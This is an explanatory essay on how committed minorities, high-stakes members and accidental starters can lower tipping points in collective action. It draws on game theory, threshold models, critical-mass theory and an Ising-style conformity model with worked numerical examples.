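# Committed minorities and initiative takers in networks: can a few zealous members lower the tipping point for the majority?

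## What is a tipping point in collective action, and who could lower it?

Collective action is what people do together for a shared goal. Most members of a group may gain if most of them take part, yet each may prefer to wait for the others. A tipping point is the value of some quantity, such as the number of people already taking part, at which the group moves from mostly waiting to mostly contributing. Economists, sociologists and physicists have all built models of tipping points, but they do not always define them by the same quantity.

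Suppose ten households in an apartment building are thinking of founding an energy cooperative to put solar panels on the roof and lower their bills. Nobody wants to be the first to pay for panels that may never be installed. But a few households might promise to pay regardless of what their neighbours do, or have so much to gain that they need little persuading. Can these few get the rest to join?

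A small minority can move the majority if contributing becomes worthwhile once enough others do it, or if people copy those around them. But if people are better off holding back however many others contribute, the neighbours have every reason to enjoy the panels and keep their money. The size of the minority needed also depends on who its members are and whom they know.

### The dilemma of a public good

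A public good is a benefit that everyone in a group shares, whether or not they helped to produce it. Suppose the panels power the lift, the stairwell lights and the common heating, and all ten households split that bill equally. Each household can put in 100 euros or hold back. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on other people's choices, call contributing "cooperating" and holding back "defecting". Every 100 euros contributed saves the building 300 euros over the years, or 30 euros per household. A household that contributes therefore gets back 30 euros for the 100 it pays, while its nine neighbours together save 270.

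*Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* (Pacheco, Santos and colleagues, 2008) gives the general form. In a group of N people, k each contribute c, the total is multiplied by a factor F, and everyone gets an equal share. A defector ends up with kFc/N and a cooperator with kFc/N − c. If F is smaller than N, a contribution returns less to the contributor than it costs. In the building, F is 3 and N is 10.

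The table shows one household's net gain in euros, using illustrative figures. The two "shared bill" columns are for the scheme just described, and the two "member discount" columns are for a different scheme, explained below.

| Other households that join | Shared bill: join | Shared bill: hold back | Member discount: join | Member discount: hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −70 | 0 | −110 | 0 |
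| 3 | 20 | 90 | 10 | 60 |
| 5 | 80 | 150 | 90 | 100 |
| 6 | 110 | 180 | 130 | 120 |
| 9 | 200 | 270 | 250 | 180 |

Under the shared bill, a household that joins is 70 euros worse off than one that holds back, in every row. If all ten households therefore hold back, they gain nothing, although each would have gained 200 euros if all had joined. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) likewise identifies universal defection (everyone holding back) as the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only state in which nobody can do better by changing course alone. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups are especially prone to this failure.

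### Why only some dilemmas can tip

The shared-bill scheme is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In *Evolution and the social contract* (2007), the philosopher Brian Skyrms illustrates the two-person version with two very tired men in a rowing boat, one behind the other, each with his own pair of oars. Both want to reach the far shore, but each prefers not to row, whatever the other does. Skyrms then seats them side by side with one oar each. A man who rows alone now only turns the boat in circles, while two who row together get across. Each man now does best to row if the other rows and to rest if the other rests.

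That second boat is a stag hunt, a game named after Rousseau's story of hunters who must all keep to their posts to catch a deer, but who may each run off after a passing hare. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) makes a hare worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, a share of the stag worth 4, and hunting stag alone worth 0. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. The choice depends on trust, because with these payoffs stag is the better bet only for a hunter who thinks the other is more than 75 percent likely to hunt stag too. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so puts the chance at one half, hunts hare.

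The energy cooperative turns into a stag hunt if members get something that outsiders do not. Suppose joining costs 110 euros. Each other member lowers the common bill by 20 euros per household and saves members a further 20 euros on the power in their own flats. Outsiders still gain from every new member, so the public good remains. *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes* (2024) calls this mixture a coordination dilemma. The difference in payoff between joining and holding back now depends on how many others join. A lone member is 110 euros worse off than an outsider. With five other members, the disadvantage is only 10 euros, and with six, a member is 10 euros better off than an outsider.

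The cooperative has a tipping point because each household that joins makes joining more attractive to the next. Once six are in, the remaining four follow one after another. Below six, each departure makes staying less attractive, and the cooperative empties. The shared bill has no such feedback. Even if five households committed themselves permanently, the other five would still face a choice between 80 euros and 150. Skyrms's 2007 lecture compares the two games in large populations whose members meet at random and gradually switch to whichever strategy has the higher payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection takes over from any starting point, while in the stag hunt the outcome depends on the initial mix.

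In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), the economist Thomas Schelling asks how large a coalition must be before its own members are better off than if nobody had acted. This number is easy to confuse with the tipping point. In the discount scheme it is four households, each of which gains 10 euros. But a fifth household would do better staying out, and any of the four would do better by leaving. A group of four or five therefore benefits its members but does not draw in others. It takes six households to get the building, in Schelling's phrase, "over the hump".

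The line between the two games is less firm than the textbook tables suggest. Schelling shows that a prisoner's dilemma can be a stag hunt with too few people in it. If the building had only six flats and the euro amounts stayed the same, a household would never have more than five neighbours, so holding back would always be the better choice. (This works only where the absolute number of members matters and not their proportion.) Repetition can have the opposite effect. Skyrms's 2001 address takes a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation yields 3, mutual defection 2, lone defection 4 and lone cooperation 1, and gives every round a 60 percent chance of being followed by another. Against a player who cooperates until the partner defects, someone using the same strategy earns 7.5 in total and a permanent defector only 7, so it is now best to cooperate with a cooperator. But two permanent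 defectors earn 5 each, and a cooperator who meets one earns 4. The tipping point is therefore high, because the cooperative strategy does better only once more than two-thirds of the population follow it.

Some cases fall in between. Pacheco and colleagues discuss three people in a boat that needs two rowers. Each person does better by rowing if only one of the others is rowing, but by resting if both are. Larger groups that need a minimum number of contributors also have a tipping point if the return is neither very low nor very high, but a population that passes it settles at a mixture of contributors and free riders.

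### Three quantities with one name

*Social tipping processes for sustainability* (2020) describes social tipping as a small change that shifts a sensitive system into a qualitatively different state through self-amplifying feedback. *Automated Detection and Structuring of Social Tipping Point Evidence* (2026) cites a review of five decades of such work that reduced twenty-three definitional features to nonlinear change, positive feedback and limited reversibility. The discount scheme has all three. Its reversibility is limited because once all ten households are members, three can leave and the other seven will still prefer to stay. These definitions don't specify what to count, and three different counts appear in the literature.

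So far we have used the number of people taking part, which is six in the building regardless of why they joined.

A committed member, or zealot, keeps to one behaviour whatever others do. The tipping point can also mean the share of committed members at which everyone else adopts their behaviour. *Tipping to Climate Action* (2025) applies this definition to social conventions. Below the critical share the old convention persists, and above it the population ends up agreeing on the new one. The smallest share of committed or early members that brings the rest along is also called the critical mass. The often-repeated figure of about a quarter mostly refers to the committed share. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) gives it as 20 to 30 percent of a population committed to the new behaviour. *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks*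 (Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2025) gives around 25 percent of people who "engage", which is a looser requirement than commitment.

*Cooperation for public goods under uncertainty* (2020), by the sociologist Jeroen Bruggeman and the physicist Rudolf Sprik, is about situations such as protests against a dictatorship, disasters and street fights, where nobody can work out costs and benefits and people go along with the majority of those they can see. Turmoil, written T, is the level of agitation (from threats, rumours or violence) that makes some people deviate from that majority by accident. Cooperation breaks out when turmoil reaches a critical level, Tc. *Spontaneous cooperation for public goods* (2018), which they wrote with Rick Quax, distinguishes Tc from the critical mass, which is the share of people who are cooperating when turmoil reaches Tc.

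"Lowering the tipping point" can therefore mean needing fewer participants, fewer zealots, or less commotion. One of these requirements can fall while another stays the same.

### Four kinds of starter

An initiative taker is anyone who acts before most others do. Conditional cooperators wait, and contribute if enough others do. People act early for different reasons, and their reason determines what they do when the effort goes badly.

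A committed household joins the empty cooperative, accepts the loss of 110 euros and stays. Staying matters as much as joining, because a group of six ordinary households may well break up before a seventh arrives. Each has five fellow members and gets 90 euros, but could get 100 by leaving. Six committed households would stay, so the seventh can count on them.

High-stakes members value the public good more than others do but still respond to them. Suppose a household with an electric car and an old boiler values every euro off its power bills at double. When three others have joined, joining is worth 130 to it and holding back is worth 120, so it joins at three, while an ordinary household waits for six. If the three drop out, it leaves too. The initiative takers in Bruggeman and Sprik's model are of this type. Bruggeman and Sprik call them "zealous", but they are not zealots in the strict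 sense, because they differ from others in having a higher interest in the good (or stronger grievances, in the paper with Quax) and still conform to their neighbours like everyone else.

A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person joins. The sociologist Mark Granovetter built a well-known model on this idea in 1978. A threshold can be low because the stakes are high for that person, or because joining is little trouble, as for a household that was about to change its supplier anyway. Schelling points out that ranking people by the number they wait for hides this difference, because those at the low end may care a great deal about what others contribute or may have little to lose. Here, "low-threshold member" means someone who moves early for a reason other than high stakes. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social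 tipping* (2020) makes a coarser distinction, between "certain" and "potential" actors.

Accidental starters contribute without any reason to. Game theorists call this kind of mistake a trembling hand. Somebody signs the wrong form or gets swept along by a rumour, and becomes a contributor who may drop out a moment later. Such accidents matter little when people have time to calculate, but much more during turmoil.

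Committed and high-stakes households can work together. If all ten households are either committed or ordinary, it takes six committed ones to bring in the others. If two of the ordinary households have high stakes instead, four committed households are enough. The two high-stakes households follow the four, and the ordinary households follow those six. The tipping point is still six participants, but fewer of them need to be committed.

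### Who sees whom

This arithmetic assumes that every household knows what the other nine are doing. Usually people see only some of the others, and a network shows which ones. Each person or household is a node, and a tie joins any two that deal with each other or at least pay attention to each other. A node's degree is its number of ties. A hub has far more ties than most nodes, like a caretaker who talks to every tenant. In his 2001 address, Skyrms imagines an extreme case, a Huntsman whom all the other hunters deal with.

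Clustering is the tendency of a person's contacts to have ties to one another, and a cluster is a subgroup with many ties inside it and few leading out. Suppose the building has two staircases with five households on each, and people know only the neighbours on their own stairs. When two households on one staircase join, they are only a fifth of the building, but they are half of the contacts of each of the other three households there. Any of those three that is willing to join once half of its contacts have joined will now do so.

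Bridging ties connect members of different subgroups, such as two friends who live on different staircases. Through such a tie, news of the cooperative can reach the staircase where nobody has joined. But the tie also adds a non-member to the four contacts of the household on the active staircase, so the share of its contacts who have joined drops from two in four to two in five.

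## Why would anyone go first?

If six households join the energy cooperative, the rest of the building will follow. But the first to join loses 110 euros, and the second and third lose almost as much. The cooperative can start only if someone accepts that loss or has a reason not to see it as one.

### Olson's argument and its exception

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that as a group grows, each person's share of the benefit shrinks and each contribution makes less difference, so people are more tempted to leave the contributing to others. Before Olson, according to the sociologist Pamela Oliver's *Formal Models of Collective Action* (1993), social scientists expected people with common interests to pursue them and looked for special explanations when they did not. Olson's remedy was the selective incentive, a private reward for taking part or a penalty for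 staying away. His critics replied that someone has to provide the incentive, and since everyone benefits when someone does, the free-rider problem returns.

Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985), in *A Theory of the Critical Mass. I*, illustrate the argument with figures. A neighbourhood of 1,000 homes learns that its school will close, which would take 20,000 dollars off the value of each home. A lawyer who charges 100,000 dollars is certain to save the school. Suppose each dollar towards the fee raises the chance of success equally, so that a contribution of 100 dollars raises it by a tenth of a percentage point. That increase is worth 20,000 dollars to the neighbourhood but only 20 dollars to the contributor, so nobody pays, and the owners together lose 20 million dollars.

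Olson allowed an exception for a member who gains so much from the good that paying its whole cost is still worthwhile. A developer who owns 50 of the homes and is about to sell them would lose a million dollars if the school closed, so paying the lawyer's whole fee would still leave the developer 900,000 dollars better off. Oliver and colleagues describe a real industrialist who was willing to give 27,000 dollars in campaign contributions for a tax change worth 15 million to him. Others stood to gain 150 million dollars from the same change. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small. The good is provided, but the majority still doesn't contribute, and the owners of the other 950 homes keep their school without paying.

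The claim about large groups holds only in some cases because the effect of size depends on costs, as Oliver and Marwell (1988) argue in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*. The lawyer charges the same whether the neighbourhood has 1,000 homes or 10,000, and the larger neighbourhood is more likely to include a developer. But in the apartment building with the shared bill, each extra household shares the savings. With 100 households instead of ten, a contribution of 100 euros would return 3 euros to the contributor instead of 30.

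People also give more than Olson's argument implies. Marwell asked high-school students to contribute to a fund that the experimenters would double and share equally among everyone, whether or not they had contributed. The students gave much more than economic theory predicted, though less than would have been best for the group. Oliver and Marwell report in *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?* that the only subjects who behaved as Olson expected were graduate students in economics.

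### A crowd that lacks one person

Olson's exceptional member provides the collective good for everyone. Another kind of starter prompts others to act, and how many join can depend on a single person. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagines 100 people in a square. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot unprompted, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

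If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody will join as the second rioter, so the riot ends with one participant. Newspapers would report a radical mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

Granovetter writes the process as r(t+1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of people rioting at time t and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The riot stops growing when F[r(t)] = r(t). *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) states that for everyone to join, more than L people must have a threshold of L or lower, for every number L from zero to one less than the size of the group. The altered crowd fails at L = 1, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or lower.

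This rule shows when extra instigators help. If one more person with threshold 0 enters the altered square, two people riot unprompted, the two people with threshold 2 join them, and the riot spreads to all 101. But if the gap were wider, with the ten people with thresholds from 1 to 10 all having a threshold of 11 instead, adding nine instigators to the original one would produce only ten rioters. Adding ten would lead all 110 people to riot. For everyone to join, the added instigators must make up the largest shortfall anywhere in the sequence, and until they do, they may attract nobody.

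These calculations assume that people respond to the number of rioters. If they respond to the share of the crowd that is rioting, each added instigator also makes the crowd larger. With one added, two rioters among 101 people make up 1.98 percent, just short of the 2 percent that the next person requires, so closing even the smallest gap takes two new instigators instead of one.

Such an exact sequence of thresholds is easy to break. Granovetter draws crowds of 100 at random from a large city in which each threshold from 0 to 99 percent is equally common. Of these crowds, 37 percent have no instigator, and another 14 percent have one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1, so just over half produce at most one rioter. Friendship can also break the sequence. When Granovetter's simulations give friends more influence than strangers, a single rioter is the most common outcome in the crowd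 where everyone would otherwise riot.

A smoother spread of thresholds also has a tipping point. Granovetter gives 100 people normally distributed thresholds with an average of 25 and varies the standard deviation. As it increases to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six, but slightly beyond that, the number jumps to nearly 100. Granovetter saw no obvious sociological explanation, but Oliver found one. A wider spread gives more people thresholds at or below zero, which means they act unprompted, and at the jump there are just enough of them to set off the people with low thresholds. Oliver puts the people who act unprompted at nearly 5 percent of the crowd, but the normal curve gives only about 2 percent, so the required minority is even smaller.

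### When a first contribution attracts others

Granovetter takes thresholds as given, while Oliver and colleagues look at what each contribution achieves. They call the relation between what a group puts in and what it gets out a production function, and one of their examples is telephoning city hall about a pothole. In a middle-class district, returns diminish, as the first call creates a 40 percent chance of a repair and further calls raise it to 70, 80, 85, 88 and 90 percent. In a poor district with little political influence, returns accelerate, as 20 calls create a 1 percent chance and 40 calls a 10 percent chance, but 60 calls worry city hall enough to raise it to 90 percent.

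The table adds two illustrative figures, 7 dollars for the time a call takes and 200 dollars for the value of the repair to an ordinary resident. The figures for the poor district are averages over each block of 20 calls.

| District | Calls already made | Added chance from one more call (percentage points) | Worth to an ordinary resident | Value of the repair at which calling pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
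| Middle-class | 0 | 40 | $80 | $17.50 |
| Middle-class | 1 | 30 | $60 | $23 |
| Middle-class | 2 | 10 | $20 | $70 |
| Middle-class | 3 | 5 | $10 | $140 |
| Middle-class | 4 | 3 | $6 | $233 |
| Poor | 0–19 | 0.05 | $0.10 | $14,000 |
| Poor | 20–39 | 0.45 | $0.90 | $1,556 |
| Poor | 40–59 | 4 | $8 | $175 |

In the middle-class district, four ordinary residents call and the rest leave it to them. An enthusiast who calls first takes the place of someone who would have called anyway. In the poor district, no ordinary resident would start, but once 40 people have called, every ordinary resident is better off calling too. Those 40 must either care far more about the road than their neighbours do or call without considering whether it is worth it to them.

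Accelerating returns create a stag hunt, while diminishing returns create a game of chicken, in which each player would rather somebody else gave way but would give way if nobody else did.

The school campaign shows the same contrast in larger sums. Suppose the first 10,000 dollars raise the chance of success to 90 percent, and the next 10,000 add only two points. An owner gains from contributing to the first instalment if they have more than 11,111 dollars at stake, and from contributing to the second if they have more than 500,000. If stakes average 20,000 dollars with a standard deviation of 27,000, about 630 of the 1,000 owners would gain from contributing to the first instalment and nobody from contributing to the second. At 2,000 dollars each, the 630 could raise 1.26 million dollars when only 10,000 is needed. The difficulty is deciding who pays, and each has reason to wait for the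 others. People who expect little of their neighbours can therefore have a reason to go first. Oliver found in 1984 that active members of neighbourhood organisations were less likely than token members to believe that their neighbours would respond to a local problem.

When each contribution achieves less than the one before, having the keenest members go first can even reduce total contributions. People with a modest interest will contribute early, while each contribution still achieves a lot, but not later. If the keenest members make the early contributions, nobody may be left who is willing and able to make the rest. In simulations by Oliver and colleagues, total contributions were as much as 20 to 30 percent lower when the most interested went first than when they went last. A donor can avoid this problem by offering to match other people's gifts, so that the others give first.

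When returns accelerate, the first contributions are the hardest to get because they achieve the least. Oliver and colleagues imagine an owner named Jones, who has 30,000 dollars at stake and 10,000 to spend. On one of their accelerating curves, the first 10,000 dollars raise the chance of saving the school by only 1.56 percentage points. That increase is worth 468 dollars to Jones, so Jones would lose 9,532 by contributing. Going first is worthwhile only for someone with more than 641,026 dollars at stake. The developer has a million at stake, so even with just 10,000 dollars in cash, the developer gains by contributing it, because the expected return is 15,600. Each contribution lowers the stake the next person needs, so a few members with high stakes can start a movement that ordinary owners will finish.

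Nobody has to go first if Jones and the neighbours sign an all-or-nothing pledge, under which everyone gets their money back unless the whole 100,000 dollars comes in. Jones then needs a stake of only a little over 10,000 dollars. But somebody has to organise the pledge, and Marwell, Oliver and Prahl later found that this is easier when the organiser has ties to the few largest contributors.

### Zeal for the sake of approval

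A first mover may also be rewarded by others who benefit from the public good. In 1988 the sociologist James Coleman used such rewards to explain why some groups with a common interest suffer from free riding while others show the opposite, an excess of zeal. He argued that people who benefit from a contribution have reason to reward the contributor, and that ties among them determine whether they do.

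Under the shared bill, a household that contributes ends up 70 euros worse off, but each of its nine neighbours gains 30. If each neighbour responds with thanks, respect or small favours worth 10 euros to the household, it receives 90 euros in total and comes out 20 ahead. Showing approval takes only a little effort, but each neighbour may still leave it to the other eight, which is likely in a building of strangers. Neighbours who know one another can notice who hasn't shown approval and encourage them to do so. The same common interest can therefore lead to free riding in a loose network and to zeal in a close-knit one.

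Approval gives people a reason to contribute before anyone else has, since it doesn't depend on the campaign's success. But their contributions are still conditional on that approval and may stop when it does, whereas a committed member in the strict sense would carry on.

Approval can also push a group too far or in the wrong direction. Oliver notes that, in Coleman's analysis, social rewards and punishments can lead a group to provide more of a public good than it is worth. Douglas Heckathorn, who built formal models of such systems, gives the example of neighbours who push one another to garden to ever higher standards. In his models, some members press others to contribute while holding back themselves. When an outside authority demands cooperation, members may use the same pressure to enforce refusal.

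### Activists on a grid

On the night of 22 February 1986, Agapito Aquino waited in Manila with six followers after a radio appeal for people to shield a group of military rebels from President Marcos. Within an hour the crowd had grown to about 10,000, and most of them belonged to no organisation. *The Power of Commitment in Cooperative Social Action* (Brichoux and Johnson, 2002) uses this episode to introduce a simulation of how a few activists who can offer only their example might set off a protest.

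Brichoux and Johnson scatter simulated citizens over a 40-by-40 grid. All want the same political change, but they protest only when they think joining will make a difference. A citizen who sees a share x of the people nearby protesting puts the chance of success at 1/(1 + e^(a − bx)). This S-shaped curve is steepest when x equals a/b, which they call the regime's resistance. The probability that a citizen protests is proportional to the steepness of the curve at x. It peaks at 99 percent when x equals a/b and falls when the cause looks either hopeless or certain to win without more help. Activists protest in every round regardless.

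With 600 citizens and resistance at one half, there was virtually no protest without activists. Brichoux and Johnson then put 20 activists into one central cell. Over 1,000 rounds, protest averaged 5.1 percent when citizens could see five cells in every direction, 17.8 percent when they could see six, and only 1.5 percent when they could see seven. A longer range lets more citizens see the activists, but it also brings more bystanders into view. At a range of six cells, the 20 activists make up about a quarter of the people whom a citizen near the centre can see, and at a range of seven they make up about a fifth.

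Against a responsive regime, with resistance at one twentieth, the activists barely changed the amount of protest. At a range of six cells, average protest was 10.4 percent without them and 9.9 percent with them. Here too, the activists encouraged free riding, as citizens near them protested less than they otherwise would have because the cause already seemed to be taken care of.

The averages come from only five runs per setting, and individual runs varied widely. In one run, the activists had almost no effect for 240 rounds, and then protest spread in spurts to 60 percent. The simulation therefore shows that 20 committed people among 600 can be enough, but it does not reliably estimate how often they will be.

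### Who starts in the laboratory

Activists in a simulation go first because they are programmed to. Margetts, John and colleagues (2013), in *Leadership without Leaders?*, wanted to know which real people go first. They had already seen that 95 percent of about 8,000 electronic petitions to the British government failed to reach 500 signatures, and that the number collected on the first day was among the best predictors of success.

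In their experiment, 186 people played a series of rounds in changing groups of seven to ten. Each player received ten tokens per round and could give some to a local cause. If the group gave at least 60 percent of its tokens, everyone received a bonus, even those who had given nothing. In the rounds that Margetts and colleagues analysed, players could see how many others had already contributed, so the order in which they joined served as a measure of their thresholds.

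Just over half of the players went first at least once, but most of them did so in only one or two rounds. Some people consistently joined early and some consistently late, while many in the middle varied from round to round. This partly supports the idea of a threshold, which appears to be a stable trait for people at the two extremes but less so for the majority in between.

Extraverts and people who believed they controlled their own fate tended to join earlier. Agreeable people, who are friendly and compassionate, joined later. People with a stronger general preference for outcomes that benefit others joined neither earlier nor later. Players who considered the causes important joined earlier on average, as expected of members with high stakes, but they were not significantly more likely to be first.

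Whether starters helped their groups succeed is less clear. Groups were more likely to reach the target when the first contribution was large and when their members were more extraverted on average. The least extraverted member's score also predicted success, but the most extraverted member's score did not. This suggests that having few reluctant members mattered more than having one bold member.

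### First movers without an explanation

Critical-mass theory explains why people follow better than it explains why anyone goes first. Granovetter states that he does not consider where preferences come from, and Oliver and colleagues also take the spread of interests and resources as given. Brichoux and Johnson borrow an answer from the political economist Timur Kuran, who suggests that dissenters may gain enough satisfaction from being true to themselves to outweigh what they lose by dissenting. That may well be right, but it does not help predict who will dissent, because almost any sacrifice is rational if the satisfaction is large enough.

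Someone may go first without a reason. Macy and Evtushenko rerun Granovetter's model with people who occasionally act before their threshold is met or fail to act after it is, with an average error rate of about 3 percent. They use the crowd of 100 at the point where turnout jumps in Granovetter's model. Without errors, nearly everyone ends up taking part in only a quarter of the random samples, but with errors this happens in all of them within about 25 rounds, because people who act early by mistake fill gaps between thresholds. In groups of ten, fewer people can make a lucky mistake, and the outcome remains hard to predict even after 100 rounds.

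The people who matter early may also not be the most extreme. Susanne Lohmann studied the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig that preceded the fall of the East German government and concluded that protest accelerated when moderates joined early. Oliver and Marwell, who emphasize highly interested members, report this challenge to their view and acknowledge that their models lack detailed empirical support.

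The followers in these theories are unusually well informed. Oliver and colleagues assume that all members know the production function and how much everyone else has given so far, and choose whatever brings the highest expected gain. They concede that such full information is often unrealistic. To be sure that 10,000 dollars would bring in the other 90,000, Jones would have to know the stakes and savings of every neighbour and work out who would follow whom.

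Many people do not seem to calculate in this way. Karl-Dieter Opp found that members of protest movements credit themselves with the influence they believe the whole movement has, which would make going first look more worthwhile than it is. In a study that Oliver reviews, Walsh and Warland spoke to people who had an opinion on restarting the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor but had not joined a group contesting the issue. Few were knowingly leaving the work to others. Most criticised the organisations, lacked the time, or said nobody had asked them.

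## How do initiative takers lower the tipping point among people who follow their neighbours?

In the conformity model of Bruggeman and colleagues, people who cannot work out a production function, such as protesters facing a line of riot police, copy the majority of those around them. This may end badly on a particular day, but conforming can still serve people well on average, and it requires only information they can see.

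If everyone starts by holding back, a crowd whose members always follow their neighbours will hold back for ever. Turmoil changes this because it makes people sometimes fail to follow their neighbours. Bruggeman and colleagues give the example of the street vendor who set himself on fire in Tunisia in December 2010, which set off a revolution. Initiative takers lower the critical turmoil, Tc, if a crowd that includes them needs less turmoil before it acts.

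### A model of magnets applied to a crowd

Physicists devised the Ising model about a century ago to explain magnets. Each atom acts like a compass needle pointing up or down. It tends to line up with its neighbours, but heat makes it flip at random. In the social version, people replace the atoms, they cooperate or defect instead of pointing up or down, and turmoil plays the role of heat.

Each person i has a behaviour S_i, which equals C for cooperating and −D for defecting, with C larger than D and both above zero. Bruggeman and his coauthors mostly set C to 1 and D to 1/2. Earlier social uses of the model usually set both to 1, which makes a crowd of defectors just as stable as a crowd of cooperators. The unequal values represent a shared interest in the public good by making agreement on cooperating count for more than agreement on defecting.

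Each tie has a weight a_ij, the share of person i's attention that goes to person j. Each person's weights add up to 1, so someone who watches four people gives each a weight of 1/4. Scaling the weights this way, called row-normalisation, makes people respond to the share of their contacts who cooperate rather than the number.

A single quantity, which physicists call energy, summarises how far people are out of step with one another:

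H = −Σ a_ij S_i S_j

The sum runs over all pairs of different people. The product of two people's behaviours is positive if they behave alike, which lowers H, and negative if they don't, which raises it. Bruggeman and Sprik interpret H divided by the number of people, n, as the crowd's average dissatisfaction.

Two people who watch only each other illustrate the dilemma. If both defect, average dissatisfaction is −1/4. If only one cooperates, it rises to 1/2. If both cooperate, it falls to −1. The pair would be most satisfied cooperating, but one of them has to cooperate first, which raises average dissatisfaction until the other follows.

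Bruggeman and Sprik define payoffs, and their model applies only if cooperation is worth more than defection. But nobody in the crowd knows the payoffs, and they do not enter the calculation. In Bruggeman and Sprik's account, conformity can lead people to a good result that they could not have calculated.

### How an accident spreads

The computer simulates the crowd by picking a person at random and working out how H would change if that person switched behaviour. The person switches if H would fall, and switches with probability e^(−rise/T) if H would rise. This procedure, which physicists call the Metropolis algorithm, makes small lapses from conformity more likely than large ones, and all lapses more likely as turmoil increases.

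When both people in a pair are defecting, the first to cooperate raises H by 1.5, or 0.75 per person. Each time the computer tries this switch, the chance that it happens is about 0.25 percent at T = 0.25 and about 5 percent at T = 0.5. Once one person is cooperating, a switch by either person lowers H, so whoever the computer picks next will switch. Half the time it picks the remaining defector and both end up cooperating; otherwise the first person goes back to defecting.

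Leaving cooperation is harder than entering it. A cooperator who defects on a cooperating partner raises H by 3, and at T = 0.25 the chance of that is about six in a million. Random slips that get a pair into cooperation are therefore unlikely to get it out again unless turmoil is very high. At that level, people switch back and forth almost regardless of their neighbours, and the share of people cooperating falls towards half.

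With these numbers, members of the crowd can join when less than a majority of their neighbours cooperate, although Bruggeman and his coauthors describe them as conforming to the majority. Each cooperating neighbour counts 1 and each defecting neighbour counts −1/2, so the two sides balance when a third of the neighbours cooperate. Above a third, a person joins without any accident. In general, the balance point is D/(C + D), which corresponds to Granovetter's threshold, except that everyone in this model has the same one.

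### Why small groups need less turmoil

The hill grows as the group gets larger. The table gives the hill's size for groups in which everybody watches everybody else, calculated from the formula for H with C = 1 and D = 1/2.

| People in the group | Accidental cooperators needed to reach the top | Total rise in H |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 33 | 25.5 |

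The first accidental switch to cooperation raises H by 1.5 in every group. In a group of ten, the second adds only 1.0 and the third 0.5, since each new cooperator has more fellow cooperators than the last. But three people must switch by accident before any of them switches back, and in a group of a hundred, 33 must. One accidental switch is hardly noticeable in a large group, whereas in a pair it is all the partner sees.

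Bruggeman and Sprik simulated random networks of up to 500 people in which four-fifths of all possible ties existed. Critical turmoil rose from roughly 0.1 in the smallest networks to roughly 0.2 in the largest, with most of the increase occurring among the smaller networks. Network size affected critical turmoil more than clustering, which lowers it, and much more than the density of ties. Critical turmoil did not depend on whether a few people had far more ties than the rest.

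These simulated values depend partly on how long the simulation runs. Bruggeman and Sprik write that below Tc the chance of crossing the hill in a finite number of steps is zero. Under the Metropolis rule, however, the chance in a finite group is very small but never quite zero, so a small group will tip at lower turmoil if the simulation runs longer. They suggest a more systematic study of the number of steps. The order of the results is not in doubt, because a lower hill is easier to cross however long the simulation runs, but the exact Tc of a group of ten is meaningful only for a given number of steps.

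Bruggeman, Weenink and Mak (2021), in *Bursts of cooperation triggered by threats in violent and other uncertain situations*, looked for the size effect in 42 videos of street fights. They counted threats, gestures and stumbles by each group's opponents as turmoil, and multiplied the duration of each by the number of people involved. In the 23 groups where fighting broke out in a burst, larger groups had faced more turmoil beforehand (correlation 0.53).

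That figure depends heavily on one case. Most of the 23 groups had two to six members, but one had 14, and it also experienced the most turmoil. Without it, the correlation in the published list of cases drops to about 0.14. The videos are consistent with the size effect but are weak evidence for it. Turmoil is also hard to measure, because the films often begin after the trouble has started and nobody knows how to weigh rude gestures against punches.

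### Critical turmoil in a large crowd

For very large crowds, Bruggeman and colleagues replace the network with a mean-field calculation, in which everyone responds to the average behaviour of the population. This average, M, is −1/2 when everybody defects and 1 when everybody cooperates. A person then cooperates with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(C + D)M/T))

At T = 0.2, 2.3 percent of a crowd of defectors cooperate by accident. Their example raises M slightly, so the share of cooperators grows to 3.0 percent and then 3.2, but it stops at 3.3 percent. At T = 0.25, the same crowd starts with 4.7 percent accidental cooperators. The share then grows to 7.1, 8.6 and 9.8 percent, and continues growing until it reaches 99.7 percent. The critical turmoil must therefore lie between T = 0.2 and T = 0.25.

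To find it exactly, Bruggeman and colleagues rewrite the two behaviours in terms of their midpoint, S0 = (C − D)/2, and half the distance between them, Δ = (C + D)/2. Cooperating is then S0 + Δ and defecting is S0 − Δ. With C = 1 and D = 1/2, S0 is 0.25 and Δ is 0.75. S0 measures people's interest in the public good. A crowd comes to rest where

M = S0 + Δ tanh(ΔM/T)

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and its value is the share of people cooperating minus the share defecting. At low turmoil the equation has three solutions. Nearly everyone defects in one, and nearly everyone cooperates in another. The third lies between them and is unstable, so a small change in either direction moves the group away from it. As turmoil increases, the defecting solution and the unstable one move towards each other until they meet and disappear at Tc, leaving only the cooperating solution.

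At the meeting point the curve on the right-hand side of the equation just touches the straight line on the left, so the two have the same slope. Writing γ for Δ/√Tc, this condition simplifies to

S0/Δ = √(1 − 1/γ²) − arcosh(γ)/γ²

where arcosh is the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine. For S0 = 0.25 and Δ = 0.75, the solution is Tc ≈ 0.241. The number has no unit, and its scale depends on how one counts the ties, so it is useful only for comparison with other values of Tc.

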